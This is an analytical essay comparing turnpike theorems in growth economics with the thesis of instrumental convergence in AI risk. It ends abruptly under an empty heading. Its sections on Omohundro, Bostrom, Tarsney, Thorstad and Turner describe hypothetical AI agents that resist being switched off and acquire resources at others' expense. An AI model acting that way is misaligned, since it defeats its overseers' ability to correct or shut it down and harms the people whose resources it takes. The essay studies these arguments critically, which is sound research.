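# Assumptions behind turnpike theorems that resource-seeking AI agents may violate

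## Turnpike theorems and their resemblance to instrumental convergence

A turnpike theorem is a result in mathematical economics about planning over a long horizon. Under its conditions, planners who want quite different things at the end should all follow the same growth path for most of the horizon, turning toward what they each want only near the end. Economists call the shared path the turnpike, after the American word for a fast toll road. Paul Samuelson conjectured the result in an unpublished 1949 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, and economists have since proved many versions of it.

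Turnpike theorems are similar in structure to instrumental convergence, the thesis in the study of AI risk that agents with widely different final goals would pursue the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources. A machine that plays chess and a machine that makes paperclips would both find energy, computers and money useful, so both might seek them.

The resemblance is useful mainly because turnpike theorems have been proved. The proofs rest on assumptions, and economists have worked out much of what happens when those assumptions fail. AI agents may well violate several of them.

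### The fastest road through a growing economy

Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow named the idea in *Linear Programming and Economic Analysis* (1958), using an analogy with driving. A driver going between two nearby towns takes the back roads, but one crossing the country goes a little out of the way to reach the turnpike, covers most of the distance on it, and leaves it near the destination. The detours at either end add a few miles however long the trip is, while the time saved grows with the distance. In the economic version, the turnpike is a mix of goods and the speed is a rate of growth.

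The turnpike is a path in a model economy that the mathematician John von Neumann published in 1937, and that appeared in English in 1945 as *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*. Goods in this economy are made mainly from other goods, and production can be circular, with one good helping to make a second that helps to make the first. Peskin (2019) points out in *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium* that the model also does not separate producers from consumers. Everything is a process with inputs and outputs, including a worker's household, which takes in food and housing and produces labour. Nobody consumes for pleasure, and all output goes back into production.

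The matrix A lists what each process uses up at the start of a period, the matrix B lists what it yields at the end, and the vector x lists how intensively the economy runs each process. The whole economy can grow by the factor α when Bx ≥ αAx, meaning that output covers the inputs needed to run every process α times as intensively next period. Von Neumann proved that, under conditions on how the processes connect, there is a largest such α and a mix of activities that attains it. The mix of goods that can grow at this fastest constant rate is called the von Neumann ray, and the rate is called the von Neumann growth rate.

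An economy with two goods, steel and grain, shows why planners with different goals end up on the same growth path. Making one unit of steel by next year uses up 0.4 units of steel and 0.1 of grain, and making one unit of grain uses up 0.2 of steel and 0.3 of grain. With two units of steel for every unit of grain, the economy can double both stocks every year. No other mix can do that, so the two-to-one mix is the von Neumann ray.

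Now put a planner in charge who wants as much grain as possible on a fixed final date and has no use for steel. The planner cannot make only grain from the start, because grain production needs steel. One year before the end, the right stocks to hold are the ones that grain production uses up: 0.67 units of steel per unit of grain. Two years before the end, the right stocks are the ones that will produce those stocks, and so on backwards. A second planner, who wants only steel, can do the same sum. These are the units of steel that each should hold per unit of grain:

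| Years before the end | Planner who wants only grain | Planner who wants only steel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 1.27 | 2.57 |
| 3 | 1.66 | 2.21 |
| 4 | 1.85 | 2.08 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 2.03 |

The gap between the two planners shrinks by roughly 60 percent with each further year from the end. Ten years before the end, an observer could not tell from the stocks which planner had which goal. Over a fifty-year horizon, the planners behave almost identically for more than forty years. The starting mix also matters little. A planner who begins with too much steel does best to leave the surplus idle and grow from the scarce grain.

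The 1958 book gave a not quite complete proof for two sectors. *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal* (Radner 1973, a reprint of a 1961 article) proved a general version in which the number of periods away from the turnpike does not depend on the length of the horizon. One can estimate the growth rate from data, as *The AI Industrial Explosion* does for a fully automated US economy.

### Final stocks or consumption along the way

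Both planners in the example value only what they hold on the last day. A second family of turnpike theorems, which descends from a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey, concerns planners who consume something every year and want to maximize their total satisfaction over the whole period. These theorems involve a different kind of turnpike.

In all these theorems, long plans resemble endless ones. HET Website's *Optimal Growth* explains that the further away the final date, the more closely the best finite plan follows the best infinite plan. But in the standard versions, where extra capital brings diminishing returns, the infinite plan leads to a fixed stock of capital (per head, if the population is growing). In Ramsey's one-good economy, this stock supports the highest satisfaction the planner can sustain. If the planner discounts the future, giving next year's satisfaction less weight than this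 year's, saving stops earlier, at the stock where one more unit of capital yields only enough to make up for the delay and for population growth. An agent of this kind accumulates capital until it reaches a target, then lives off what that capital produces.

The final-stock version is the one that resembles the AI that never stops acquiring resources, so "the turnpike theorem" means that version from here on. This choice matters because which version fits an AI agent depends on the agent's goal. An agent whose task is to have as many paperclips as possible on some distant date fits the final-stock version well, while one whose task is to keep a building comfortable every day looks more like Ramsey's planner. It is not obvious which kind of goal future AI systems will tend to have.

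### What instrumental convergence claims

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include improving themselves, protecting themselves, keeping the same goals, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't win games once it is switched off, so it has reason to resist being switched off. It also has reason to acquire more space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal, including winning at chess, and it has no built-in concern for who suffers as a result. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later companion to *The Basic AI Drives*, adds that an agent that gets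 resources sooner can use them for longer and can keep others from using them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the instrumental convergence thesis its name and usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal across a wide range of goals and situations.

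Bostrom's argument about resources depends heavily on technology. Mature technology can convert matter and energy into nearly anything, so they are useful for nearly any goal. It also makes them easy to get. A single self-replicating spacecraft (a "von Neumann probe", after the same von Neumann) could start the colonisation of a large part of the universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build defences, or computers to plan with. Bostrom's central case is a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals. Expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that lack an easy way to do it, or for agents competing with others of similar power, for instance because a rival has already taken the resources within reach. Bostrom says that nobody yet understands how strategic considerations complicate the picture.

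### How strong the claim is

Two recent papers by philosophers address different questions about the instrumental convergence thesis. Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) examines how likely an agent is to choose the more powerful position when an observer knows nothing about its goals. David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines how far an agent would go to gain power.

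Tarsney imagines an agent that moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events and maximises expected utility. To represent ignorance, Tarsney draws the agent's utility function at random. The draw favours no outcome over another, excludes no region of possible utility functions, and has probability zero of making the agent indifferent to everything. A ranking of positions is *weakly* convergent if such an agent is always at least as likely to pick the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower, *strictly* convergent if it is always more likely to, and *absolutely* convergent if it picks the higher one with probability one. Power is the range of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about. Tarsney proves that ranking one position above another is strictly convergent when it offers all the other's options and more, and absolutely convergent when its range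 extends the other's in every direction. An agent would even run some risk to reach a position with such an extended range. General-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power might extend an agent's range in this way, though Tarsney admits that this takes "quite a bit of idealization".

Most real choices open some options and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking that covers all such cases can be even weakly convergent. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, each worth 1 if the agent finds it good and 0 if bad. In one position, the agent can rule out any single outcome and face equal chances of the other three. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that finds only one outcome bad prefers the first position, where its expected utility is 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that finds only one outcome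 good prefers the second, where its expected utility is 1/2 rather than 1/3. Someone who doesn't know which kind of agent is more common can't predict the choice.

Tarsney concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis has an element of truth but may not predict much. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would be attractive to agents with almost any goal. It predicts rather little for agents in a world like the present one, where there are many centres of power and seeking more has large downsides. Tarsney also concedes that the paper gives no reason to think real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

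Thorstad separates three claims. Goal Realization is that certain things would help with a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is that they would pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Arguments about AI catastrophe need the third claim, and Thorstad's main complaint is that their defenders mostly support the first. Money helps with most of what people want, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also value other people's welfare, fairness and the law.

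Thorstad then examines the best-known formal argument, a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They proved, roughly, that actions which keep more options open are optimal for most ways of reassigning an agent's rewards among states of the world, so most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. They conjectured, but did not prove, that this extends to acquiring resources. Thorstad adds that the counting is fragile. If the shutdown state is replaced with a large sealed network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep, the same theorem makes entering that network optimal for most reassignments. In any case, the number of ways to reassign an agent's rewards is a poor guide to which values training would give it.

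This last objection seems strong. Thorstad's evidence that trained agents would have moderate values is weaker, since it includes a language model's answer to a hypothetical question, which was that it would not infect all of humanity with tumours to speed up cancer research. Thorstad grants that power is useful for many goals, and that some flawed goals will arise in training and escape detection. He concludes only that the leading arguments do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which could still be true.

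### The analogy, term by term

| Turnpike theorem | Instrumental convergence |
|---|---|
| Preference over final stocks | Final goal |
| Mix of capital goods on the von Neumann ray | General-purpose resources, such as energy, matter and computers |
| Long horizon, with no weight on anything before the end | Patience |
| Starting stocks | The agent's initial resources |
| Leaving the turnpike near the end | Turning resources into paperclips, or whatever the goal requires |
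| One planner in charge of the whole economy | Bostrom's singleton |

The resemblance is imperfect because the theorem's planners have a narrower range of goals than Bostrom's agents. Radner says one of the two most restrictive conditions is that the planner's preference over final stocks be homogeneous, which means that scaling all the stocks up or down together never changes which mix the planner prefers. A planner who wants 32 paperclips and no more does not meet this condition. Bostrom argues that such an agent could still use extra resources to recheck its count, but that is a separate argument that the theorem does not support.

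Turnpike theorems and instrumental convergence are also less alike on patience than they seem. The planner in the theorem gives no weight to anything before the final date, so impatience never comes up. Bostrom argues that an agent that discounts the future gives less weight both to the resources a later probe would use and to the benefit it would bring, so there is no date after which expansion stops being worthwhile. That seems right, but it does not show that a very impatient agent would start expanding, and Bostrom acknowledges elsewhere that a high discount rate could discourage investment.

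The most important mismatch is that the theorem's surprising result concerns the proportions in which a planner accumulates resources, while arguments about AI mostly concern the amount. A planner who values only final stocks has no reason to consume early, so it is unsurprising that this planner accumulates. It is more surprising that planners accumulate steel and grain in the same proportions whatever final stocks they value. The theorem therefore supports the claim that different goals lead to the same resources much better than the claim that any goal leads to acquiring as many resources as possible, which it comes close to assuming.

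In return, the turnpike theorem gives planners with different goals a nearly common ranking of resources, which Tarsney shows is unavailable in general. In the steel-and-grain economy, planners with long horizons rank nearly all starting stocks in the same order whether they want steel or grain, even when one stock has more steel and the other more grain. This is consistent with Tarsney's result because the theorem assumes a specific technology and goals that concern the goods it can make, both of which Tarsney leaves out. Tarsney objects that earlier power-seeking theorems give only limited support to a general thesis because they rest on substantial assumptions about goals or environments. The same objection applies to the turnpike theorem, and how much support it gives depends on whether its assumptions would hold for an AI agent.

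The theorem is about efficient growth. It has no bearing on taking resources from others or gaining power over them, because the planner is the only agent in the economy. The planner also has preferences only over final stocks, so it cannot care how they came about. At best this is a case of Goal Realization, and also of Goal Pursuit for agents that really are single-minded optimisers. Tarsney makes a related point about power in general, using the example of friends ordering pizza who will each go along with whatever anyone suggests. Each friend has complete power over the toppings, and nobody has lost power. Tarsney thinks it plausible that power becomes at least partly competitive once agents want different things and will not defer, but leaves the formal question open.

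### Five assumptions and four tests

The theorem rests on five assumptions about the planner's world.

- The technology is convex: any mixture of two feasible production plans is also feasible. This rules out increasing returns, where doubling all inputs more than doubles output, and so it rules out advantages that come from sheer size.
- The technology does not change. The processes available on the last day are the ones available on the first.
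- The economy is closed. The planner cannot buy, borrow, find or take anything from outside.
- There is one optimiser. A single planner with a single objective directs every stock in the economy.
- There are no rivals. Nobody else acts to get ahead of the planner, block the planner's plans or seize the planner's stocks.

Economists have studied failures of all five assumptions. Their findings can be compared using four tests. In each case, the benchmark is the theorem with all its assumptions satisfied.

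Goal independence means that the middle of the optimal path is the same whatever the final goal. The theorem has this property for the goals it covers. A result showing that the property holds for more kinds of goal, or under weaker assumptions, would strengthen the analogy. The analogy would be much weaker if a result showed that the final goal determines the agent's path for most of the horizon, because an observer would then have to know the goal to predict the behaviour.

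The test for start independence is whether agents with different starting stocks eventually follow the same path. The theorem also meets this test, provided that the planner starts with at least a little of every good. The analogy is stronger if even an agent with almost nothing ends up on the common path, but weaker if small agents should permanently act differently from large ones, in which case it probably holds only for agents above some size.

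An agent accumulates first if it builds stocks for most of the horizon and leaves spending on its goal to the end. When the agent values only its final stocks, this pattern follows almost by construction. The pattern is therefore stronger evidence for the analogy with instrumental convergence when the agent also values things along the way or could lose what it has saved. Results in which the agent should spend early or stop growing at some moderate size weaken the analogy.

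The theorem gives no result on one test, whether the agent's accumulation leaves others worse off. The analogy is stronger, and closer to what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, if accumulation takes resources or control from other agents, and weaker if they keep what they had or gain from trading with the agent.

Breaking an assumption can strengthen the resemblance on one test and weaken it on another. For example, rivals might make an agent's accumulation more harmful to others while also making its best path depend more on who those rivals are. A single overall score would hide these opposing effects. Goal independence should probably get the most weight, because without it agents with different goals would have no common path to converge on.

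## How the turnpike proof works and where each assumption enters

Radner's proof puts a lower and an upper bound on what the best plan can achieve. The lower bound is what the planner would get by growing along the von Neumann ray, the turnpike, for the whole horizon. The upper bound comes from a set of prices at which no stock can gain value faster than the von Neumann growth rate. Both bounds grow at that rate, so their ratio does not depend on the length of the horizon. Each period away from the turnpike lowers the most the plan can achieve, so only a limited number of such periods are possible before the plan does worse than the lower bound.

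### Supporting prices

On the von Neumann ray, Bx ≥ αAx with the largest possible α, where A stands for inputs, B for outputs and x for the intensity of each process. Von Neumann proved that there is also a list of prices p, not all zero, for which

pB ≤ αpA.

At these prices, the output of every process is worth at most α times as much as its inputs. Multiplying the first inequality by the prices and the second by the intensities shows that output on the ray is worth exactly α times as much as its inputs.

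In *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, the α on the price side is an interest factor. A business that borrowed at this rate to buy its inputs could at best break even. A good in surplus has a price of zero, and nobody runs a process that makes a loss. Von Neumann proved that the interest factor equals the growth factor and that there is only one such number, even where several price lists or several mixes of activity are possible in equilibrium. To prove this, he assumed that every process uses or makes at least a small amount of every good. Otherwise the economy might break up into unconnected parts.

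These are the supporting prices, which measure how much a unit of each good adds to long-run growth. They do not require a market, because a planner who owned everything could calculate them from the technology.

Von Neumann's model can include wear and long projects. It accounts for wear by counting a one-year-old machine as a different good from a new one. It splits long projects into one-period steps and counts the half-finished product as another good. The model's serious restrictions are that returns to scale are constant and that natural resources and labour "can be expanded in unlimited quantities".

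### A planner who wants only one of two goods

From here on it is simpler to describe production by the goods themselves, so x now stands for the amounts that go in and y for the amounts that come out. Suppose there are two goods, and

y1 + y2 = 4√(x1·x2).

One unit of each good makes four units in total, which the planner can split between the two goods in any proportion. If the planner takes two of each, the stocks have doubled. Because of the square root, a large stock of one good is nearly useless without the other.

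The supporting price of each good is 1. At these prices the inputs are worth x1 + x2 and the output is worth 4√(x1·x2). Since √(x1·x2) is never more than the average of x1 and x2, the output is worth at most twice the inputs, and exactly twice only when x1 = x2. The growth factor α is therefore 2, and the von Neumann ray is an equal mix of the two goods.

Now suppose a planner starts with one unit of each good, has ten periods, and wants only good 1 at the end. Nine periods of balanced growth give 512 units of each good. In the tenth, the planner turns all of it into good 1 and gets 2,048 units. No plan can do better, because the starting stock is worth 2 and its value can at most double each period.

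A more impatient planner might start favouring good 1 immediately. Suppose the first period's four units are 90 percent good 1, and the planner keeps this share until the final switch. Since 4√(0.9 × 0.1) = 1.2, each later period multiplies the stock by only 1.2. The planner ends with about 21 units of good 1, about one percent of what it could have made by waiting until the final switch to favour that good.

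### From value loss to a limit on time

Radner's general proof starts with a lemma about value loss, the shortfall at supporting prices from spending a period away from the turnpike. The lemma uses a threshold for being away, such as any input mix at least as lopsided as 60 to 40. For each threshold, there is a number δ, less than 1, such that a period beyond the threshold multiplies the value of the stock by at most δα instead of α. In the two-good economy, δ is about 0.98 for a threshold of 60 to 40, and 0.6 for 90 to 10.

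The proof needs a single δ that works for every mix beyond the threshold, at every scale. Constant returns make this possible, because only proportions matter and the possible proportions form a closed and bounded set. Growth in value reaches a maximum on the part of that set beyond the threshold. This maximum is less than α if nothing off the ray breaks even at the supporting prices.

Emil Panek's *The minimal-time growth problem and turnpike effect in the stationary Gale economy* (2021) gives a modern version of the proof. Its requirement that nothing else breaks even applies only to the mix of inputs. The two-good economy meets this requirement but would fail a stricter one that also covered outputs, because one unit of each good can become four units of good 1 with no loss of value. This is also why the switch in the last period loses no value.

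The next step is to find a lower bound on the value of the best plan. The planner starts with stocks k(0), which include at least a little of every good, and can throw away any surplus until what remains, c, lies on the ray. From c the economy can grow by a factor of α each period, reaching α^T·c after T periods. Let u measure how much the planner values a final stock, and suppose that multiplying the stock by any positive number multiplies u by the same number. This comparison path is then worth α^T·u(c), and because the planner could follow it, the best plan is worth at least that much.

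For the ceiling, scale the prices so that the planner never values a final stock at more than its price: u(z) ≤ p·z. This already holds for the planner who wants good 1, since the amount of good 1 is at most the total. Suppose the best plan spends n periods beyond the threshold. Its value grows by at most δα in those periods and by at most α in the others. Putting everything together gives

α^T·u(c) ≤ u(k(T)) ≤ p·k(T) ≤ δ^n·α^T·p·k(0).

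The factor α^T appears at both ends and cancels, which leaves

n ≤ ln(p·k(0) / u(c)) / ln(1/δ).

The horizon T has dropped out, which is Radner's theorem. The limit depends only on the technology, the starting stocks and the goal.

For the planner who wants good 1, u(c) is 1 and p·k(0) is 2, which gives these limits:

| Share of the larger good in the inputs | Growth in value per period | Most periods at that share or higher |
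|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.96 | 33 |
| 70% | 1.83 | 7 |
| 80% | 1.60 | 3 |
| 90% | 1.20 | 1 |

A limit of 33 has no effect on a horizon of ten periods. The theorem restricts behavior only when the horizon is long compared with these limits, which are large wherever a small imbalance causes little loss.

The limits are also looser than they need to be, because the comparison path stays balanced to the end and half of its final stock is good 2, which this planner does not want. If the path switches to good 1 in the last period, the floor doubles and equals the ceiling. The best plan then cannot spend any period off the ray.

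The starting stock affects the limit only through a logarithm. A planner with a million units of good 1 and one unit of good 2 could throw away all but one unit of good 1 and grow from there. Starting with this stock raises the limit for a 90 percent share from 1 period to 27, though the true number is 1 because a single period can turn the stock into 2,000 units of each good. A planner with no good 2 can never produce anything, so the theorem needs some condition on the start. Panek shows that the planner can lack some goods at first, as long as it can reach a stock that contains all of them or lies on the turnpike.

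The proof also needs u(c) to be positive, meaning the planner has some use for the goods on the ray. The ray contains no paperclips, because nothing else is made from them, but the argument still works for a planner who wants them if the comparison path leaves the ray in time to make them. If the two-good economy could also make paperclips, one for one with its other outputs, then nine balanced periods followed by one of making paperclips would yield 2,048 of them, and no plan could beat that. If the conversion took five periods instead of one, the floor would be lower by a fixed factor and the limit on n higher by a fixed amount. So the final goal doesn't have to be a useful resource. This matters for the analogy because the goals in arguments about AI usually aren't.

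The proof limits the number of periods the path spends away from the turnpike but does not determine when they occur. Showing that the path joins the turnpike once and leaves it at most once requires a stronger result. Panek (2021), in *The minimal-time growth problem and 'very strong' turnpike theorem*, proved one for planners who want to reach a target as soon as possible. If the best path is unique and the target mix is not too far from the ray, then once the path is exactly on the turnpike, it leaves only in the last period, if at all.

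Economists use "turnpike" for several patterns, and the differences matter for goal independence and start independence. Khan and Piazza (2009), in *Classical Turnpike Theory and the Economics of Forestry*, trace the distinctions to Lionel McKenzie. Plans with the same starting stocks and different final ones cluster early. Plans that differ at both ends cluster in the middle, which is what Samuelson conjectured and Radner proved. Plans with no end date and different starting stocks cluster late. Much of the later literature, including McKenzie's own surveys, mostly uses "turnpike" for late clustering. A theorem of that kind compares planners who have the same goal, so it supports start independence but not goal independence.

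### Where the assumptions enter

The proof uses **convex technology** to get the supporting prices, which set the ceiling. For each feasible way of producing, consider y − αx, the output minus α times the inputs. This difference can't be positive for every good at once, or the economy could grow faster than α. If the technology is convex, these differences form a convex set, and a standard theorem of geometry gives a flat surface that separates the set from the region where every good's difference is positive. The tilt of that surface gives the prices. If the technology is not convex, there may be no such surface. Suppose the two-good economy made 4·x1·x2 units instead. Doubling the inputs would quadruple the output, and a large enough economy would outgrow any fixed ceiling. Suitable prices can also fail to exist with S-shaped production, where returns increase at first and diminish later.

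**Constant returns** let the comparison path keep growing. Convexity rules out increasing returns but allows diminishing ones, so constant returns are a separate, sixth assumption. If total output were 4(x1·x2)^0.4, for example, the technology would be convex, but doubling the inputs would raise output by only 74 percent. Starting from one unit of each good, the economy would double in the first period, then grow more slowly and never exceed 32 units of each. Planners with different goals would still do best to hold equal stocks until the last period and then switch. But for most of a long horizon, the economy would stay near 32 units of each good instead of continuing to grow.

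A fixed supply of land or energy can have this effect, which is why von Neumann's assumption of unlimited natural resources goes with the assumption of constant returns. An agent confined to one planet would eventually reach such limits. The theorem fits this agent only over intermediate horizons, which are long enough for its optimal path to spend most of the time near the turnpike but end before resources become scarce.

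**Unchanging technology** lets the proof use the same prices and the same α in every period. If technology changes, both can differ between periods, and a stock can gain or lose value simply because prices change. Panek (2020), in *Almost "very strong" multilane turnpike effect in a non-stationary Gale economy*, therefore assumes that prices never rise and do not change sharply once the path has reached the turnpike. McKenzie (1976), in *Turnpike Theory*, extended the value-loss method to time-dependent models that may have no balanced path.

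The proof assumes **a closed economy**, where each period's inputs come out of the previous period's output. Without this assumption, the value of the stock could grow by more than α per period, because a loan, a gift or a discovery can add inputs from elsewhere. Trade can also remove the value loss. If outsiders would swap the two goods one for one, a planner who made mostly good 1 could trade back to an equal mix before each period and lose nothing.

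**A single optimiser** justifies the claim that the chosen path is at least as good as the comparison path, because the claim requires someone to rank paths for the whole economy by one standard, u. When many owners pursue different goals, nobody ranks paths this way, although economists have proved versions of the theorem for competitive markets by other means.

**The absence of rivals** keeps the comparison path available. A planner who expects others to seize or block a growing stock cannot count on α^T·c, so the floor drops. If the planner takes things from others, the ceiling fails instead, because inputs arrive from outside the planner's economy.

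The damage from a broken assumption depends largely on growth rates. If a rival or a shortage lowers the floor by a fixed factor, the limit on n rises by a fixed amount and the theorem survives. The damage is much greater if the floor grows more slowly than the ceiling. If the planner can count on a growth factor of only g, less than α, the limit on n becomes roughly T·ln(α/g)/ln(1/δ), which increases with the horizon. In the two-good economy with g = 1.5, the proof would allow the planner to spend 56 percent of any long horizon with a 90 percent share of one good, and would set no limit on time spent at a 70 percent share.

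Even then, only the proof has failed. The best plan might still follow the turnpike for some other reason.

### Goals that can be satisfied

Radner called two conditions the most restrictive. Preferences must be homogeneous, as already mentioned, and the von Neumann ray must be the only direction of growth that maximises profit at the supporting prices.

Homogeneity enters when the proof values the comparison path at α^T·u(c). Panek (2019), in *A Non-Stationary Gale Economy with Limit Technology, Multilane Turnpike and General Form*, notes that economists usually choose a concave u that doubles when all stocks double. Any measure of satisfaction that ranks final stocks in the same order as such a u gives the same best plans, because the model contains no risk. The condition therefore allows a planner whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of the number of paperclips. The proof can also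 handle a planner who first wants 32 units of good 1 and then as much good 2 as possible, because the first 32 units hardly affect the calculation over a long horizon.

A planner who wants 32 units of good 1 and nothing more has no reason to be efficient over a long horizon, and therefore no particular reason to use the turnpike. The floor stops at 32 while the ceiling keeps doubling, so the limit on n grows with the horizon. In the two-good economy, four periods are enough to make 32 units. With thirteen or more, even the wasteful plan that holds 90 percent of its stock in good 1 yields more than 32, so it is as good as any other plan. The planner could also do nothing for years and start growing near the end.

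The turnpike result holds again when the planner starts from given stocks and wants to reach a fixed target in the fewest periods, a case Panek studied. The target can be a total value at supporting prices or a minimum amount of each good. For both kinds of target, the number of periods spent away from the turnpike has a limit that does not depend on the target's size. For the second kind, this requires that the targets do not become ever more lopsided as they grow. In the two-good economy, a planner who wants a million units of good 1 needs 19 periods with balanced growth and a final switch, but 70 with a 90 percent share of good 1 after the first period.

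So a limited goal does not by itself remove the resemblance to instrumental convergence. The size of the target and the value of reaching it early matter more. An agent with a very large target and a reason to hurry would grow like one with an unlimited goal until it reached the target, and then it would have no reason to keep growing. An agent with a small target would have a path so short that it had hardly any middle.

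### Many mixes that break even

Radner's other condition fails in the steel-and-grain economy, even though that economy has a turnpike. If steel and grain both have a price of 1, each process turns inputs worth 0.5 into output worth 1. Each process therefore doubles the value of its inputs, which is the most any process can do, and so does every combination of the two. A planner who uses the whole stock loses no value by being away from the two-to-one mix. The lemma therefore provides no δ, but planners with different goals still converge quickly on that mix.

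McKenzie (1963), in *Turnpike Theorems for a Generalized Leontief Model*, dealt with cases like this in two stages. The von Neumann facet is the set of all production plans that break even at the supporting prices. It is a flat piece of the technology's boundary and contains the ray. Leaving the facet does cause a value loss so, by Radner's argument, efficient plans stay near it for most of a long horizon. McKenzie then proved that, in certain models, efficient plans also approach the ray itself.

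In the steel-and-grain economy, staying on the facet means leaving nothing idle. This second stage holds because doing so makes any departure from two units of steel per unit of grain grow until waste is unavoidable. Suppose the planner starts with 2.2 units of steel per unit of grain. To use everything up, the planner must produce 2.56 units of steel per unit of grain in the first year, 3.92 in the second and 127 in the third. The two processes can only use up a stock completely if it has between 0.67 and 4 units of steel per unit of grain, so in the fourth year most of the steel must lie idle. A plan that wastes nothing for decades must therefore stay extremely close to two-to-one until its last few years.

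In general, the facet argument gives a weaker limit than Radner's. The share of time spent away from the ray becomes arbitrarily small as the horizon grows, but the number of periods away may have no fixed bound.

The argument also depends on how plans behave on the facet. Suppose each unit of good 1 becomes two units of good 2, and each unit of good 2 becomes two units of good 1. The fastest balanced growth again doubles equal stocks, and both processes break even at equal prices. But a planner who starts with three units of good 1 and one of good 2 will have two and six the next period, then twelve and four. The ratio stays at 3 to 1, with the more plentiful good alternating each period, so start independence fails however long the horizon. To rule this out, economists add the stability condition that any plan that stays on the facet forever must approach the ray.

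Goal independence can also fail if many different mixes grow equally fast. Panek calls a bundle of such rays a multilane turnpike, and proves that the best plans stay close to the bundle for all but a limited number of periods. Planners with different goals may still follow different rays within it. In the extreme case, an economy turns x1 units of good 1 and x2 units of good 2 into 2(x1 + x2) units in total, split between the goods in any way, so every mix can double. A planner who wants good 1 can convert everything to good 1 in the first period without losing any output, so the plan may reveal the final goal for the whole horizon.

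The turnpike is therefore narrow only when resources depend on each other for production. Computers, power plants and factories do seem to depend on each other in this way with present technology, which would give an agent that reinvests in them a reason to hold them in similar proportions whatever its final goals. Bostrom's argument concerns future technology that can convert matter and energy into nearly anything. If such conversions took few resources, nearly every mix of resources would be on the turnpike. Agents with different goals might still have reason to acquire as much as possible, but the theorem would no longer imply that they acquire the same things.

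## Increasing returns: several destinations and critical starting sizes

With constant returns, an agent with a thousand times the stocks should do the same things on a thousand times the scale. Production often doesn't scale this way; half a chip factory, for example, makes no chips. Kamihigashi and Roy (2003), in *A Nonsmooth, Nonconvex Model of Optimal Growth*, list fixed costs, threshold effects and economies of scale among the reasons.

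If increasing returns eventually run out, the economy may have more than one long-run destination, and the starting stock determines which one the planner should head for. If they don't run out, growth keeps speeding up and there is no von Neumann growth rate.

Economists have mostly studied increasing returns in economies with a single good and a Ramsey-style planner, who consumes something every period and discounts the future. The results are good evidence about start independence but poor evidence about goal independence, because with one good, planners have no mix of resources to agree or disagree on.

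### Stocks that no price supports

Suppose that k units of capital, used up in production, make

f(k) = 4k²/(1+k²)

units of output by the next period. The planner divides this output between consumption and new capital. A graph of f is S-shaped: output rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off below 4. Each extra unit of capital adds more than the last until k is about 0.58, and output per unit of capital is highest at k = 1, where one unit becomes two.

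Below k = 1, no price can support the planner's choice of scale, because no price makes that scale the most profitable. Suppose a unit of capital costs w units of output. If w is 2 or more, running at any scale below 1 makes a loss, so shutting down is better. If w is less than 2, running at a scale of 1 makes more profit than running at any smaller scale. A planner who starts with half a unit of capital and wants to grow must therefore pass through scales that a profit-maximizer would not choose at any price.

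This breaks only part of the turnpike proof. For a planner who gives every period equal weight, total consumption over the horizon is the first period's output, plus f(k) − k for each later stock, minus the capital left at the end. The quantity f(k) − k has a maximum of 1.28, reached only at k = 1.61, so every period spent far from 1.61 falls short of that maximum, much like a value loss. The proof's ceiling therefore still holds, but its floor fails because the comparison path has to reach 1.61 first, and from some starting stocks it can't.

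### A stock too small to grow

The planner can maintain the capital stock only if f(k) is at least k, which in this example requires a stock between 0.268 and 3.73. Below 0.268, the stock shrinks even if the planner consumes nothing. If the planner reinvests everything for seven periods, a starting stock of 0.26 falls to 0.018, while a starting stock of 0.28 grows to 2.4.

Skiba (1978), in *Optimal Growth with a Convex-Concave Production Function*, analysed S-shaped production in continuous time. Dechert and Nishimura (1983) gave the standard treatment in discrete time, which Akao, Kamihigashi and Nishimura (2011) restate under slightly weaker assumptions in *Monotonicity and Continuity of the Critical Capital Stock in the Dechert-Nishimura Model*. In the discrete-time model, each extra unit of consumption adds less to the planner's satisfaction than the one before, and the first small amounts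 are extremely valuable. The discount factor β is the weight on next period's satisfaction relative to this period's.

Under these conditions, every optimal path rises throughout, falls throughout or stays constant, and it always approaches a steady state, meaning a stock that is optimal to maintain forever. If optimal paths can approach a steady state above zero, there is also a critical stock. The best plan runs capital down toward zero from any start below the critical stock and leads to the same target from any start above it. That target is the larger of the two stocks at which β·f′(k) = 1, meaning that the discounted extra output from one more unit of capital equals that unit.

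Kamihigashi and Roy use a "gain function" to explain why there are two destinations. The gain from a stock is β·f(k) − k, the discounted output minus the capital used up. They prove that a planner never moves in a direction where no higher gain is available. With β = 0.96, the gain in the example is zero at k = 0, falls to −0.07 at k = 0.135, rises back to zero at 0.281, peaks at 1.16 when k = 1.57, and declines after that. A planner between 0.281 and 1.57 can reach a higher gain only by growing, so the best plan is to grow. A planner below 0.268 cannot grow. Between 0.268 and 0.281 the gain is slightly negative and higher gains are available in both directions, so the critical stock must lie in this range.

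Nishimura (2015), in *Critical capital stock in a continuous-time growth model*, notes that the critical stock need not be a steady state, which makes it hard to characterise. A planner who starts exactly there may have two equally good plans, one in which the stock grows and one in which it shrinks.

### Patience and the critical stock

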